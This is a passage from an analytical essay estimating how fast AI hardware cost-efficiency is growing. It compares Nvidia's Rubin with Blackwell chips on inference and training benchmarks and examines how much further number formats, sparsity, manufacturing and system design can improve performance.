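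The tenfold gain depended on the baseline. CoreWeave had compared Rubin with GB200 running 2025 software. Against that baseline, Rubin's gain in tokens per megawatt was under 3 times at low speeds, about 10 times at 150 tokens per second per user and about 6 times near 200. Engineers had since made GB200 much faster. Against GB300 running July 2026 software, Rubin produced about 2 times as many tokens per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user and about 4 times as many near 200. At 300 the ratio was 5.4, but only because GB300 was at its last workable setting. (The article's introduction gives 5.4 as the gain over GB200, but this must be a mistake, because GB200 can't reach 300 tokens per second.)

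The gains per dollar were smaller because Rubin costs more per hour. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin GPU costs its owner $3.57 an hour, including electricity and the data center, compared with $1.84 for GB200 and $2.36 for GB300. Rubin produced about 1.5 times as many tokens per dollar as GB200 on current software at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, and 3 times as many at 200 to 250. It produced a little over 2 times as many tokens per dollar as the 2025 baseline at low speeds, and nearly 8 times as many at 150 tokens per second.

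Turning these into yearly rates requires the time between the systems. GB200 went on sale in the last quarter of 2024. GB300 was in full production by August 2025, according to the Nvidia earnings call that VectorShift reposted. CoreWeave opened Rubin to customers on 30 September 2026, so the last quarter of 2026 is a reasonable date for its first volume shipments. That puts Rubin about 2 years after GB200 and 1.25 years after GB300.

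| Measure | Baseline | Tokens per second per user | Rubin's gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per megawatt | GB300, July 2026 software | up to 100 | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| Per megawatt | GB300, July 2026 software | about 200 | 4 times | 3.0 times |
| Per megawatt | GB200, 2025 software | 150 | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| Per dollar | GB200, July 2026 software | up to 100 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
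| Per dollar | GB200, July 2026 software | 200 to 250 | 3 times | 1.7 times |
| Per dollar | GB200, 2025 software | 150 | 8 times | 2.8 times |

The per-dollar rates are lower, so they limit constant-cost growth. They range from 1.2 to 2.8 times a year for the same pair of machines. The dates add some uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the main increase in Blackwell sales in early to mid-2025. Counting from then would shorten the interval to perhaps 1.75 years and raise the highest per-dollar rate to 3.3 times a year.

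Neither baseline is quite right for measuring progress. The 2025 baseline compares both machines early in their lives, but it overstates the gain because Rubin started with better software. Rubin can run the kernels (the small programs that carry out each step of the calculation on a GPU) that engineers wrote for Blackwell, while Blackwell could not run those written for Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200. Part of the tenfold gain therefore comes from more than a year's work on Blackwell software. The 2026 baseline understates the gain because it compares mature Blackwell software with early Rubin software. Ibarra and colleagues expect Rubin's lead to widen as its software improves.

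The choice of baseline matters much less at low speeds. Up to 100 tokens per second, Rubin's gain per dollar is about 1.2 times a year on the newer baseline and a little under 1.5 on the older one, close to the long-run rate for peak performance. At these speeds, output per GPU grew less than raw operations did. A Rubin GPU costs 1.9 times as much per hour as a GB200, so 1.5 times as many tokens per dollar implies about 2.9 times as many tokens per GPU, while peak 4-bit performance rose 3.5 times. Output per GPU grew more than operations only at higher speeds, rising about 5.8 times at 200 tokens per second.

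Most current use is probably in the slower range. Ibarra and colleagues describe 150 tokens per second as about 50% faster than the "fast mode" that developers sell for frontier models, which puts fast mode at about 100. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes that users expect at least 35. Demand may well shift toward higher speeds as they become cheaper, especially for agents, which must finish one step before starting the next. Rubin's gains at 200 tokens per second would then matter more than they do now.

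### Tests on agentic work

CoreWeave's test probably understates Rubin's advantage on current work, because DeepSeek R1 is an old and fairly small model, and requests of 9,000 tokens put little pressure on memory. SemiAnalysis built AgentX, a newer part of InferenceX, to represent coding agents. It replays recorded sessions with their original request lengths and the pauses while an agent runs a tool. Most of each request repeats earlier text, so a system that can store and find old caches avoids reprocessing much of that text.

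Nvidia ran this workload on its own machines for its August announcement. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that Rubin delivered up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, at up to 35 times lower cost per token. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the results. Over 1.25 years, gains of that size would mean that throughput per megawatt grew 15 times a year and tokens per dollar grew 17 times a year, which can't be the pace at which the hardware improves.

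NVIDIA states in a technical account of the same test that the 30-fold figure applies at 160 tokens per second per user. In SemiAnalysis's AgentX data for DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300 handles 103,380 tokens per second per GPU at 96 tokens per second per user, but only 6,914 at 159. These counts are presumably so high because they include input, most of it from the cache. NVIDIA therefore chose a speed at which GB300's throughput had already fallen by more than nine tenths. Even the older B200, another Blackwell chip, did 15% better than GB300 at that speed.

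Thirty times 6,914 is about 207,000, so for the same power, Rubin at 160 tokens per second would do about twice as much work as GB300 does at 96. Both speed and volume improve substantially, but by far less than thirtyfold. The calculation is rough because the two sets of tests may differ in software and in how they define speed.

The 35-fold figure for cost is puzzling because Ibarra and colleagues found that Rubin's lead per dollar was smaller than its lead per megawatt. Perhaps the two maximum figures come from different speeds, or Nvidia assumed different costs.

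SemiAnalysis published its own AgentX results for Rubin in September, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket* summarizes them. At 170 tokens per second, Rubin delivered up to 67 times the throughput per dollar of GB300, but the modeled revenue from a gigawatt of Rubin was only 39% higher than from a gigawatt of GB300 in its strongest configuration. The figures differ so much because GB300 produces almost nothing at the speed used for the first, while the second uses a setting that suits it. The second figure is more informative for an operator who can choose the setting, and it implies a gain of about 1.3 times a year. But revenue depends on what customers pay for fast and slow tokens, so it isn't a pure measure of output.

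Large gains can also appear at low speeds. In November, Nvidia submitted Rubin to MLPerf Endpoints, a new test of agentic inference from the industry consortium MLCommons. Nvidia reported that Rubin had more than ten times the throughput per watt of GB300 on Kimi K3 at only 50 tokens per second. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) gives the settings of both systems in a footnote.

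| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests in progress | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power | 101 kilowatts | 60 kilowatts |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

The ratio is 11, but Rubin had 32 requests in progress per GPU and GB300 had one, so GB300 got almost no benefit from batching. Kimi K3 is a very large model, which lowers the speed per user that GB300 can sustain efficiently. Still, GB300 reached about 215 tokens per second per user on Kimi K3 in Nvidia's AgentX tests, so it seems unlikely that one request per GPU is the most it can handle at 50 tokens per second. The MLPerf speed includes the wait for the first token and the AgentX figure may not, which could explain part of the difference. MLCommons had also not yet verified the Rubin result.

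A more useful comparison from the same test uses equal numbers of requests in progress, which avoids the effect of batch size (NVIDIA, 2026). Rubin answered 3 to 5 times as fast as GB300 across three models, although this doesn't adjust for Rubin's higher cost and power.

The best customer evidence comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin and was the first company to use Rubin at CoreWeave. Mynavi News reports that Cognition measured up to 4.8 times as many tokens per GPU on Rubin as on GB200, at equal interactivity, for its own model SWE-2. Dividing by the 1.9-fold rise in cost per GPU-hour gives about 2.5 times as many tokens per dollar, or a gain of nearly 1.6 times a year. This is one company's "up to" figure, and Cognition pays rental prices, which may not follow the owner's costs. But the workload is real and current, and the result is much closer to the independent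 estimates than to Nvidia's.

### The world's capacity for agentic inference

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index is the source of the earlier estimate that the world's agentic inference capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. According to the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many agentic requests a chip can serve at once. The standard request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. A chip's score therefore depends on its memory capacity, memory bandwidth, links and support for short number formats, as well as its arithmetic speed. Epoch AI adds up the scores of all the AI chips sold so far.

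On this index, one GB300 equals eight H200s, but its lead in peak 8-bit operations is far smaller. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the world's agentic capacity but only 50% of its peak compute. The gap between 4.6 and 2.6 thus reflects a change in the kind of chip data centers use.

Both figures are totals that grew largely because buyers installed more chips, so neither is a constant-cost rate. The earlier estimate of about 2.6 times a year at constant cost relied on the ratio between them, and there are signs that growth won't stay that fast. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, so the capacity added by new sales grew more slowly than the installed total. If the compute in new sales grew about 2.5 times a year, as it has since 2024, the ratio falls from almost 1.8 to 1.3 and the constant-cost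 estimate falls to about 2 times a year.

The index also supports a more favorable calculation. Epoch AI estimates that Rubin will serve about 2.2 times as many agentic requests per GPU as GB300, which makes one Rubin GPU equal to nearly 18 H200s. Buyers were already purchasing the H200 in mid-2024, so output per GPU grew 3.2 times a year over about 2.5 years. If chip prices kept rising by about 1.2 times a year, output per dollar would have grown about 2.6 times a year, well inside Huang's range.

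However, most of that growth came from the step from Hopper to Blackwell, when Nvidia went from eight closely linked GPUs to 72. Rubin's 2.2-fold gain over GB300 falls to only about 1.45-fold per dollar at the hourly costs that Ibarra and colleagues give, or 1.35-fold a year. Epoch AI itself expects growth in agentic capacity to slow.

The index is also calculated from hardware specifications and does not account for how mature the software is. When Epoch AI checked it against GB300 running Kimi K3, actual throughput was about half the predicted level. The growth rate would be unaffected if every chip fell short by the same proportion, but if newer chips fall further short, perhaps because their software is less mature, the true growth was below 4.6 times.

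### Software gains on unchanged chips

Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) write in *InferenceMAX™* that new hardware brings a jump in performance every year, and software adds continuous gains in between. Huang has credited software with making Hopper chips five times faster after their release. Comparing Rubin with the two GB200 baselines gives an independent estimate of the software gain for Blackwell. At 200 tokens per second, Rubin's cost advantage over GB200 is 5 times with 2025 software but 3 times over the same chips in July 2026, so software had made GB200 about 1.7 times more cost-effective. At 150 tokens per second, the gain must have been between 2.7 and 5 times.

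Performance can improve even faster for new models. SemiAnalysis headlined a "100x performance improvement in 26 Days" for DeepSeek V4, measured from its release day. That figure reflects how badly a new model runs before engineers adapt the software to it more than it reflects growth in compute.

Whether such gains count as compute growth depends on the reason for measuring it. If compute means the operations a chip can do, software adds none. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an important case, assigning prefill and decode to different GPUs, which makes better use of the chips without changing their peak performance or bandwidth. Speculative decoding has a similar effect. The system guesses several tokens with little computation, and the main model checks them all in one step. Wrong guesses waste some operations,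 but the chips fetch the weights fewer times for each token they produce. In both cases the owner gets more work for the same money and energy, so a test of Huang's claim should include these gains.

But software gains of this sort don't compound as hardware gains do. If a chip runs at 20% of its peak, better use of it can raise output fivefold at most, and engineers have to repeat much of the work when a new design arrives. Suppose hardware performance doubles every two years, and software triples each generation's output between launch and maturity. Output then rises sixfold from the launch of one generation to the maturity of the next, but it only doubles from maturity to maturity, which is 1.41 times a year. A seller can truthfully report both gains, but multiplying them overstates the long-run rate.

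Rubin is a partial exception, because it can reuse Blackwell's kernels. Nvidia's next generation, Feynman, will probably not have this advantage. Ibarra and colleagues call it a completely new architecture that will require engineers to rewrite many kernels.

Other software reduces the number of operations a task needs. For example, a system that reuses cached text doesn't have to process that text again. The chip's peak doesn't limit these reductions, so they could in principle continue for longer. But they are improvements in algorithms, so including them in both compute growth and algorithmic progress would count them twice.

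### Gains in training

Training benefits less from most of this. The text is known in advance, so chips can process many tokens in parallel and use each weight many times after fetching it. Arithmetic is then usually the main limit. Training also has no user waiting for the next token.

The November MLPerf results fit this account. Koparkar reports that Rubin trained models up to 2 times as fast per GPU as GB300, on the same day that Nvidia announced the tenfold gain in inference. Rubin's circuits also do about twice as many 8-bit and 4-bit operations as Blackwell's, according to Ibarra and colleagues, so the training gain is about what one would expect from the faster arithmetic alone. After allowing for the higher hourly cost of a Rubin GPU, doubling the training speed gives 1.3 times as much training per dollar, or 1.25 times a year. Communication between GPUs slowed training only slightly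 in this test. Using four times as many Rubin GPUs cut the time to train a version of DeepSeek V3 from 16 minutes to four, at about 97% efficiency.

Reinforcement learning combines training and inference. A model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Producing those attempts is inference, but users aren't waiting for them, so developers can use large batches. Cognition measured 3.8 times as many output tokens per GPU as on GB200, which works out to about 2 times as many per dollar, or a gain of about 1.4 times a year. A developer that moves more of its training budget into reinforcement learning should therefore gain somewhat more from new hardware than the MLPerf training results suggest, but on this evidence the gain would still be less than a doubling every year.

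## Where the gains come from and which can be repeated

Whether hardware can keep improving until 2034 depends on what has been improving it. Over ten years, growth of two times a year requires ten doublings, and growth of three times a year requires almost sixteen. One way to test premise 2 is to estimate how many doublings each source of progress can still provide.

### Dally's thousandfold gain

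Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave the best-known breakdown of the gains at Hot Chips, a chip design conference. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) charts the peak inference speed of a single Nvidia chip, which rose from 3.94 trillion operations per second for the K20X in 2012 to 4,000 trillion for the H100. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) adds the Blackwell B200, at 20,000 trillion.

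| Source of the gain | Up to the H100 | Up to the B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 times | 32 times |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 times | 12.5 times |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| Sparsity | 2 times | 2 times |
| Larger chip area | not listed | 2 times |
| All together | 1,000 times | 4,800 times |

The factors in the first column multiply to exactly 1,000 and agree with NVIDIA's article about the talk. Those in the second multiply to roughly the 5,000-fold total that Dally gave.

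How much credit each source gets depends partly on convention. The Next Platform, reporting on the same talk, credited number formats with only a factor of 4, because an 8-bit number is a quarter as long as a 32-bit one, and architecture with a factor of 100. Dally's factor of 16 fits the multiplication circuits. To multiply two numbers, a chip combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so numbers a quarter as long need about a sixteenth of the work. In Dally's energy table, multiplying 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and 8-bit integers 0.2. But using the shorter numbers cuts memory traffic only fourfold.

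Complex instructions save energy by spreading a fixed overhead over more arithmetic. A GPU has to fetch and decode each instruction and fetch the numbers it uses, which takes about 30 picojoules in Dally's example. An instruction for a single 16-bit multiplication and addition uses only 1.5 picojoules for the arithmetic itself, a twentieth of the overhead. Newer instructions multiply whole blocks of numbers, so they do 110 to 160 picojoules of arithmetic for the same overhead. Little more can be saved this way, because Dally puts the remaining overhead at 16% to 22% of the total energy, and removing all of it would cut energy use by a factor of only about 1.2.

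The manufacturing gain comes from smaller transistors, which use less energy and take up less space. Sparsity lets the chip skip multiplications by zero.

Some of the growth came from bigger chips that draw more power. Dally reports that performance rose 5,000-fold in 12 years, a factor of 2.0 a year, but performance per watt rose only 1,250-fold, a factor of 1.8 a year. Power per chip therefore rose fourfold. Chip area doubled, so power per square millimeter must have roughly doubled too.

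The B200 consists of two dies (pieces of silicon), each as large as the manufacturing equipment can print. Rubin also has two, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) describes Rubin's successor, Rubin Ultra, as a four-die GPU. Adding dies makes each GPU faster, but cost and power rise roughly in proportion, so it contributes little to growth at constant cost.

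### How far number formats can shrink

Between 2012 and 2024, the shortest number format that Nvidia's chips could run fast went from 32 bits to 4, which is three halvings. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1.

The move to 4 bits is also an example of co-design, in which engineers change chips, networks, software and models together so that they work well with one another. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, which is too coarse for most of the numbers in a neural network. In Nvidia's format, NVFP4, each group of 16 numbers therefore shares a scale factor, which the chip applies as it multiplies. Developers also had to find training methods that tolerate the rounding errors. Training benefits from the move to 4 bits only when the chip has 4-bit circuits and developers use these methods.

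Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, compared such methods on two language models of 8 billion and about 30 billion parameters, each trained on up to a trillion tokens. With the best method, training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was less than 1.2% higher than with 16-bit training for the smaller model and less than 0.81% higher for the larger one. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a gap below 0.6% for a bigger model, with similar benchmark scores, and stable 4-bit training on up to 25 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning also appears to work in 4-bit. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), 4-bit training with 8-bit text generation came within 2% of the full-precision result.

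4-bit training works, but not for the whole model. When every layer used 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model became unstable after 300 billion tokens, so Agrusa and colleagues kept the last 15% of layers in 16 bits. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extends 4-bit arithmetic to the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to each other, but keeps the most sensitive multiplications in 16 bits.

These exceptions matter more than their share of the work suggests. Rubin does 35 quadrillion dense 4-bit operations per second but only 4 quadrillion 16-bit ones. If 15% of the arithmetic needs 16 bits, the average speed is

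1 ÷ (0.85 ÷ 35 + 0.15 ÷ 4) = 16 quadrillion operations per second,

which is less than half the 4-bit peak. Doubling the 4-bit speed again would raise the average to only 20 quadrillion. If 8 bits turned out to be enough for the sensitive layers, the average on Rubin would be about 30 quadrillion, so there is still something to gain from better training methods.

For inference, 4-bit numbers can work well if developers prepare the model for them, but simply converting a model to 4 bits can make it perform much worse. In *Heterogeneity-Aware Microscaling for Efficient Low-Bit LLM Inference* (2026), Gemma-4 12B's average score on tests with images and text fell from 72.3% with 16-bit numbers to between 51.7% and 60.2% with two versions of a standard 4-bit format. With a more elaborate 4-bit format, it scored 66.6%.

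Below 4 bits, researchers disagree about how much accuracy models lose. Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, attribute much of the disagreement to different tests and conversion methods. They trained models of up to 3.9 billion parameters with weights of different lengths and fitted a formula for each model's effective size:

effective size = N × (1 − e^(−P ÷ 3.32))

Here N is the number of weights and P is the number of bits per weight. Memory use is N × P, so using fewer bits per weight leaves room for more weights. The formula implies that, for a fixed amount of memory, going from about 8 bits to 4 makes the model effectively 1.5 times larger. Going from 4 to 2 multiplies its effective size by another 1.3, and going from 2 to 1 by only 1.15.

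Maskey and colleagues find that 1-bit weights give the best results for a fixed memory budget. But their 1-bit model has 31 billion parameters, compared with 4 billion for the 16-bit model that uses about as much memory, so it does about eight times as many multiplications per token. 1-bit weights are therefore a good choice when memory is the limit, as it often is in decode, but not when arithmetic is.

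Current GPUs also have no circuits for 2-bit arithmetic. *Bit-by-Bit* (2026) used special software instead. This made one matrix operation more than ten times as fast as an ordinary 16-bit version, but a whole 8-billion-parameter model generated text only 1.5 times as fast.

Rubin takes a smaller step, from 4 bits to about 3, and only for stored weights. Ibarra and colleagues explain that each weight becomes a 3-bit index into a table of eight values. Each block of 512 weights shares one table, whose eight 8-bit entries take up 64 bits, so the total is 3 + 64 ÷ 512 = 3.125 bits per weight. The eight values needn't be evenly spaced, so developers can put more of them where the weights cluster. It is uncertain whether this is as accurate as NVFP4, because 512 weights share a table, while NVFP4 adjusts its scale for every 16.

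For Kimi K3, this format would reduce the weights from about 1,490 gigabytes to 1,090, so they would fit on four Rubin GPUs instead of six. When fetching weights is the bottleneck, decode could run up to 1.36 times as fast. The arithmetic would not get faster, because the chip looks up each weight and then multiplies in 8 bits.

Engineers can also make arithmetic more efficient without shortening the numbers. Dally favors logarithmic formats, in which multiplication becomes addition. *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (2026) describes a related method that replaces multiplications with shifts and additions, and estimates that this cuts energy per weight by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4. The saving applies only to the multiplications, so total energy falls by less when most of it goes into moving data.

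### Why sparsity has gone largely unused

The factor of 2 for sparsity in Dally's breakdown appears on the data sheet, but few developers have benefited from it. Since the A100, Nvidia's chips can double their speed if two of every four consecutive weights are zero. According to Ibarra and colleagues, "nobody used it", because developers had to remove half the weights and retrain the model.

Removing half of a model's weights can also ruin it. In *SlideSparse*, Shao, Hao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with the same settings at three levels of sparsity. Average accuracy on reasoning tests was 54.0% with all the weights, 51.6% with a quarter of them removed and 15.3% with half removed in Nvidia's pattern. The chips didn't support removing a quarter, so Shao and colleagues rearranged the weights to fit Nvidia's pattern, which made a 7-billion-parameter model 1.33 times as fast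 when arithmetic was the limit. Removing half the weights doesn't always double the speed either. On a B200, *SpenseGPT* (2026) found little speedup for small batches, and sometimes a slowdown.

This was a failure of co-design, since Nvidia built circuits for a kind of model that developers didn't want to make. Without sparsity, Dally's thousandfold gain falls to about 500-fold.

Rubin applies the same two-of-four pattern to activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs, so developers don't have to remove weights or retrain. In the attention mechanism, the chip computes all the relevance scores for earlier tokens, then keeps two of every four and uses only those in the remaining steps. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that these later steps run about twice as fast.

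The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Motivating Next-Gen Accelerators with Flexible (N:M) Activation Sparsity* (2025) found that four language models kept more accuracy when researchers removed activations than when they removed the same share of weights. But the two-of-four pattern did much worse than a looser pattern that keeps 16 of every 32 values. In July 2026, Ibarra and colleagues noted that Nvidia had published no accuracy data. A month later, Nvidia presented results in which sparse models scored about as well as dense ones, according to ServeTheHome. Nvidia chose those tests, so it is too early to count the full gain. Even on the data sheet, Rubin's sparse rate of 50 quadrillion operations per second is only 1.43 times its dense rate.

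### What manufacturing still adds

Published roadmaps show no fixed end point for manufacturing gains, unlike the other sources in Dally's list, but the gains from each new process have become smaller. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, reports these gains for its processes. A designer can take the full increase in speed or the full reduction in power, but not both.

| Process | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density |
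|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | N16 | up to 30% higher | up to 55% lower | 3 times (logic) |
| N2P | N3E | 18% higher | 36% lower | 1.2 times (logic) |
| A16 | N2P | 8% to 10% higher | 15% to 20% lower | up to 1.1 times (whole chip) |
| A14, due in 2028 | N2 | up to 15% higher | up to 30% lower | over 1.2 times (logic) |

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14* gives the total gain across processes from 2018 to 2028. Power efficiency improves 4.2 times, or about two doublings, which is 15% a year. If designers use the gain for speed instead, chips run 1.83 times as fast, which is 6% a year.

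Density matters most for cost because it determines how many transistors fit on a piece of silicon, and its growth has slowed more than that of energy efficiency. Nvidia's next new architecture, Feynman, will use the A16 process, according to Jon Peddie Research (2026). Moving from N3E to N2P and then to A16 would cut the energy per operation by a factor of 1.8 to 2, but raise chip density only about 1.27 times. Unless the price per unit of silicon falls, manufacturing improvements will therefore raise performance per dollar less than performance per watt.

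### Gains from the whole system

Huang's "at scale, not at chip" suggests that most of the growth he hopes for would come from outside Dally's list. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* reports that inference throughput per megawatt has improved a millionfold over six generations of chips, far more than Dally's 1,250-fold gain in peak efficiency over 12 years. Part of the difference probably comes from comparing systems at speeds the old chips could barely reach, but system design has also produced large gains.

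**Joining chips.** The step from 8 closely linked GPUs to 72 was among the largest of these gains, but the next step may bring less. If 8 Rubin GPUs shared one copy of Kimi K3's weights, the weights would fill 65% of their memory and leave about 100 gigabytes per GPU for users' caches. Across 72 GPUs, the weights would fill only 7% and leave about 267 gigabytes per GPU. Doubling the group to 144 GPUs would raise that to 278 gigabytes, only 4% more. A larger group can still answer each user faster, because more GPUs fetch the weights at once. It would also suit much larger models, but those need more calculation per token.

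Nvidia plans larger groups anyway. SemiAnalysis (2026) describes systems that link 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs or 1,152 Feynman GPUs across several racks, using Nvidia's first optical connections inside such a group. Optical links can carry data between racks, which is too far for copper cables at these speeds. However, Tom's Hardware reports that the next version of NVLink will give each GPU the same bandwidth as Rubin's, 3.6 terabytes per second.

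Ibarra and colleagues report that CoreWeave ran prefill and decode on different GPUs and spread the model's experts across the rack on both GB200 and Rubin. The baseline therefore already includes both techniques, so they can't provide the same gain again.

The next step is to build a different chip for each kind of work. Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* (2026) reports a supply-chain analyst's prediction that Nvidia will release Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill, in early 2027. According to the article, prefill is more than half of today's inference work. If it were half, and a specialized chip did it at half the cost, the total cost of inference would fall by a quarter and each dollar would buy 1.33 times as much inference. The saving may be smaller than Nvidia first intended, because the chip will reportedly use the same expensive memory as Rubin instead of the cheaper memory in the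 original design.

For decode, Nvidia offers the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips built for fast token generation. Nvidia says it increases throughput per megawatt by up to 35 times when it works alongside Rubin on very large models. That figure is for a premium service with very low delays, so it doesn't represent the average gain. SemiAnalysis also describes splitting decode itself, with attention on one kind of chip and the rest of the model on another. Each split removes some waste, but the pieces of work get smaller and operators have to guess the right mix of chips in advance.

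The largest remaining source of gains is probably reducing the energy used to move data to and from memory. In Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit word from ordinary memory outside the chip takes 640 picojoules, compared with 50 from a large memory on the chip and 5 from a small one next to the arithmetic circuits. Even a read from the small memory takes more energy than the multiplication that uses the data.

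AI chips already use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor. NVIDIA says Rubin's HBM4 has 2.8 times the bandwidth of Blackwell's memory, partly because the connection is twice as wide. But a Rubin GPU costs 1.9 times as much per hour as a GB200, so bandwidth per dollar rose only about 1.45 times in two years. That nearly matches Rubin's measured gain in tokens per dollar at ordinary speeds.

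Feynman is supposed to go further, with custom HBM and vertically stacked processor dies, which shorten the distance data travels. Stacking is new for Nvidia's processors, but Ibarra and colleagues point out that AMD has done something similar since its MI300X. The benefits of stacking are therefore plausible, though AMD's experience gives no reason to expect a tenfold gain.

**Cooling and power.** Nvidia reports that a Blackwell site uses 1.25 watts for each watt that reaches the computers, while a Rubin site uses 1.1. That is a 14% gain, and perfect cooling would add at most another 10%. Nvidia also expects better power management to let operators fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power supply. Operators still have to buy those GPUs, so the change saves energy but doesn't make compute cheaper in the same proportion.

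**AI in chip design.** Nvidia's Hopper chips contain nearly 13,000 circuits designed by AI, according to a company statement quoted by The Chip Letter. So far, such tools have had a modest measured effect on the finished chip. According to a TSMC slide described by Tom's Hardware, automated layout tools and better wiring together cut power by 7%.

The effect on design speed is larger. NVIDIA reports that running design software on GPUs makes some steps up to 15 times faster, and that preparing a photomask, the template for printing a chip, can take a night instead of two weeks. Faster design could bring new ideas to market sooner. It might also let engineers search for better architectures with help from AI agents, which have become far more capable since Hopper. That could matter more than the 7%, but factories would still need time to build and test each new chip.

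### Nvidia's roadmap after Rubin

Rubin Ultra is due in the second half of 2027, with up to 144 GPUs in a new rack called Kyber, according to heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026). Feynman should follow in 2028. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026) notes that the public roadmap ends with Feynman, so it covers about four of the ten years Huang was talking about.

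Even this part of the plan may slip. In July 2026, James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, relayed a SemiAnalysis report that problems with a circuit board inside Kyber had delayed the rack and that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap design after customers objected. Later that month Nvidia said "our roadmap is intact" and Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin, but Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, noted that Huang did not address the reported Kyber delay. If the report is right, the gains from larger groups of GPUs will arrive about a year late, a serious delay for a forecast that requires at least a doubling every year.

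### One-time gains or a chain of them

A rough budget shows how much new ideas would have to contribute. Suppose that both remaining halvings of number formats double performance, Rubin's sparsity delivers a full doubling, the last instruction overhead disappears and manufacturing improves efficiency 4.2 times in the next decade, as it did in the last. Together, these give

2 × 2 × 2 × 1.2 × 4.2 = about 40 times,

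or 1.45 times a year. This is generous, since it assumes no loss of accuracy and uses the gain per watt, which is larger than the gain per dollar. To reach even the lower end of Huang's range, other improvements would have to supply another factor of 25. For the upper end, they would have to supply nearly 1,500.

Dally's own outlook is similar. On 13 November 2024, six days after Huang's podcast came out, Dally said he expected another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. Multiplying that by 4.2 for manufacturing, which he didn't include, gives 42. He also expected a factor of 10 to 100 from more efficient and specialized models, but that would be algorithmic progress. He gave no dates, so he may not have meant these figures as a ten-year limit. Still, they are much easier to reconcile with the past rate of 1.3 to 1.5 times a year than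 with Huang's hope.

Besides the size of this budget, the sources of past gains give reason to expect slower progress. The journalist Joel Hruska, quoted by The Chip Letter, argued in 2020 that manufacturers had been "picking low-hanging fruit" and would eventually run out. Number formats and complex instructions together explain about 70% of Dally's total gain on a logarithmic scale. Both have hard limits, because a number needs at least one bit and instruction overhead can't fall below zero. Past growth was fast because engineers had these two unusually large inefficiencies to remove, so it is weak evidence of how fast growth will be once they are gone.

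On the other hand, a list of known improvements will always look too short, because engineers develop new ones as the old ones run out. People have predicted the end of Moore's law for decades, and The Chip Letter points out that researchers kept finding ways to extend it. A similar list drawn up for AI chips in 2012 would probably have left out matrix instructions, 4-bit training and racks of 72 linked GPUs, which turned out to matter most. A reader's comment on The Chip Letter's article gives the example of disk storage, which for years grew faster than Moore's law through successive changes to the disks, the reading heads and the data encoding. Nvidia also has far more money and engineers now than it had in 2012, and AI can do part of the work.

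This is a good reason to expect that progress will continue and that the budget of 40 times is too low, but a weaker reason to expect doubling every year. Moore's law was about the most successful chain of one-time gains in the history of technology, and even it delivered a doubling only every two years. AI chips beat that rate per watt by shortening numbers from 32 bits to 4, which contributed a factor of 32 in Dally's account. To supply the missing factor of 25, Nvidia would need to find another gain almost as large and put it into mass production by 2034. The most likely candidate is moving data with less energy, because fetching a number still takes much more energy than multiplying it.

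## Physical limits on the energy used per operation

Even new ideas can't reduce a circuit's energy use below the physical minimum for its switches and wires. For the digital transistors in today's chips, the best available estimate of that minimum is about 1/200 of the energy an H100 uses per operation. That allows seven or eight doublings of efficiency, fewer than the ten or more that Huang's hope requires.

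### Dennard scaling and its end

A chip computes by charging and discharging transistors and wires. Each switch uses an amount of energy proportional to

capacitance × voltage²,

where capacitance is the charge a part takes up per volt. Multiplying this by the clock frequency gives the power. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore’s Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, lists this relation under Dennard scaling, the pattern by which the power of each transistor shrank as speed and density rose.

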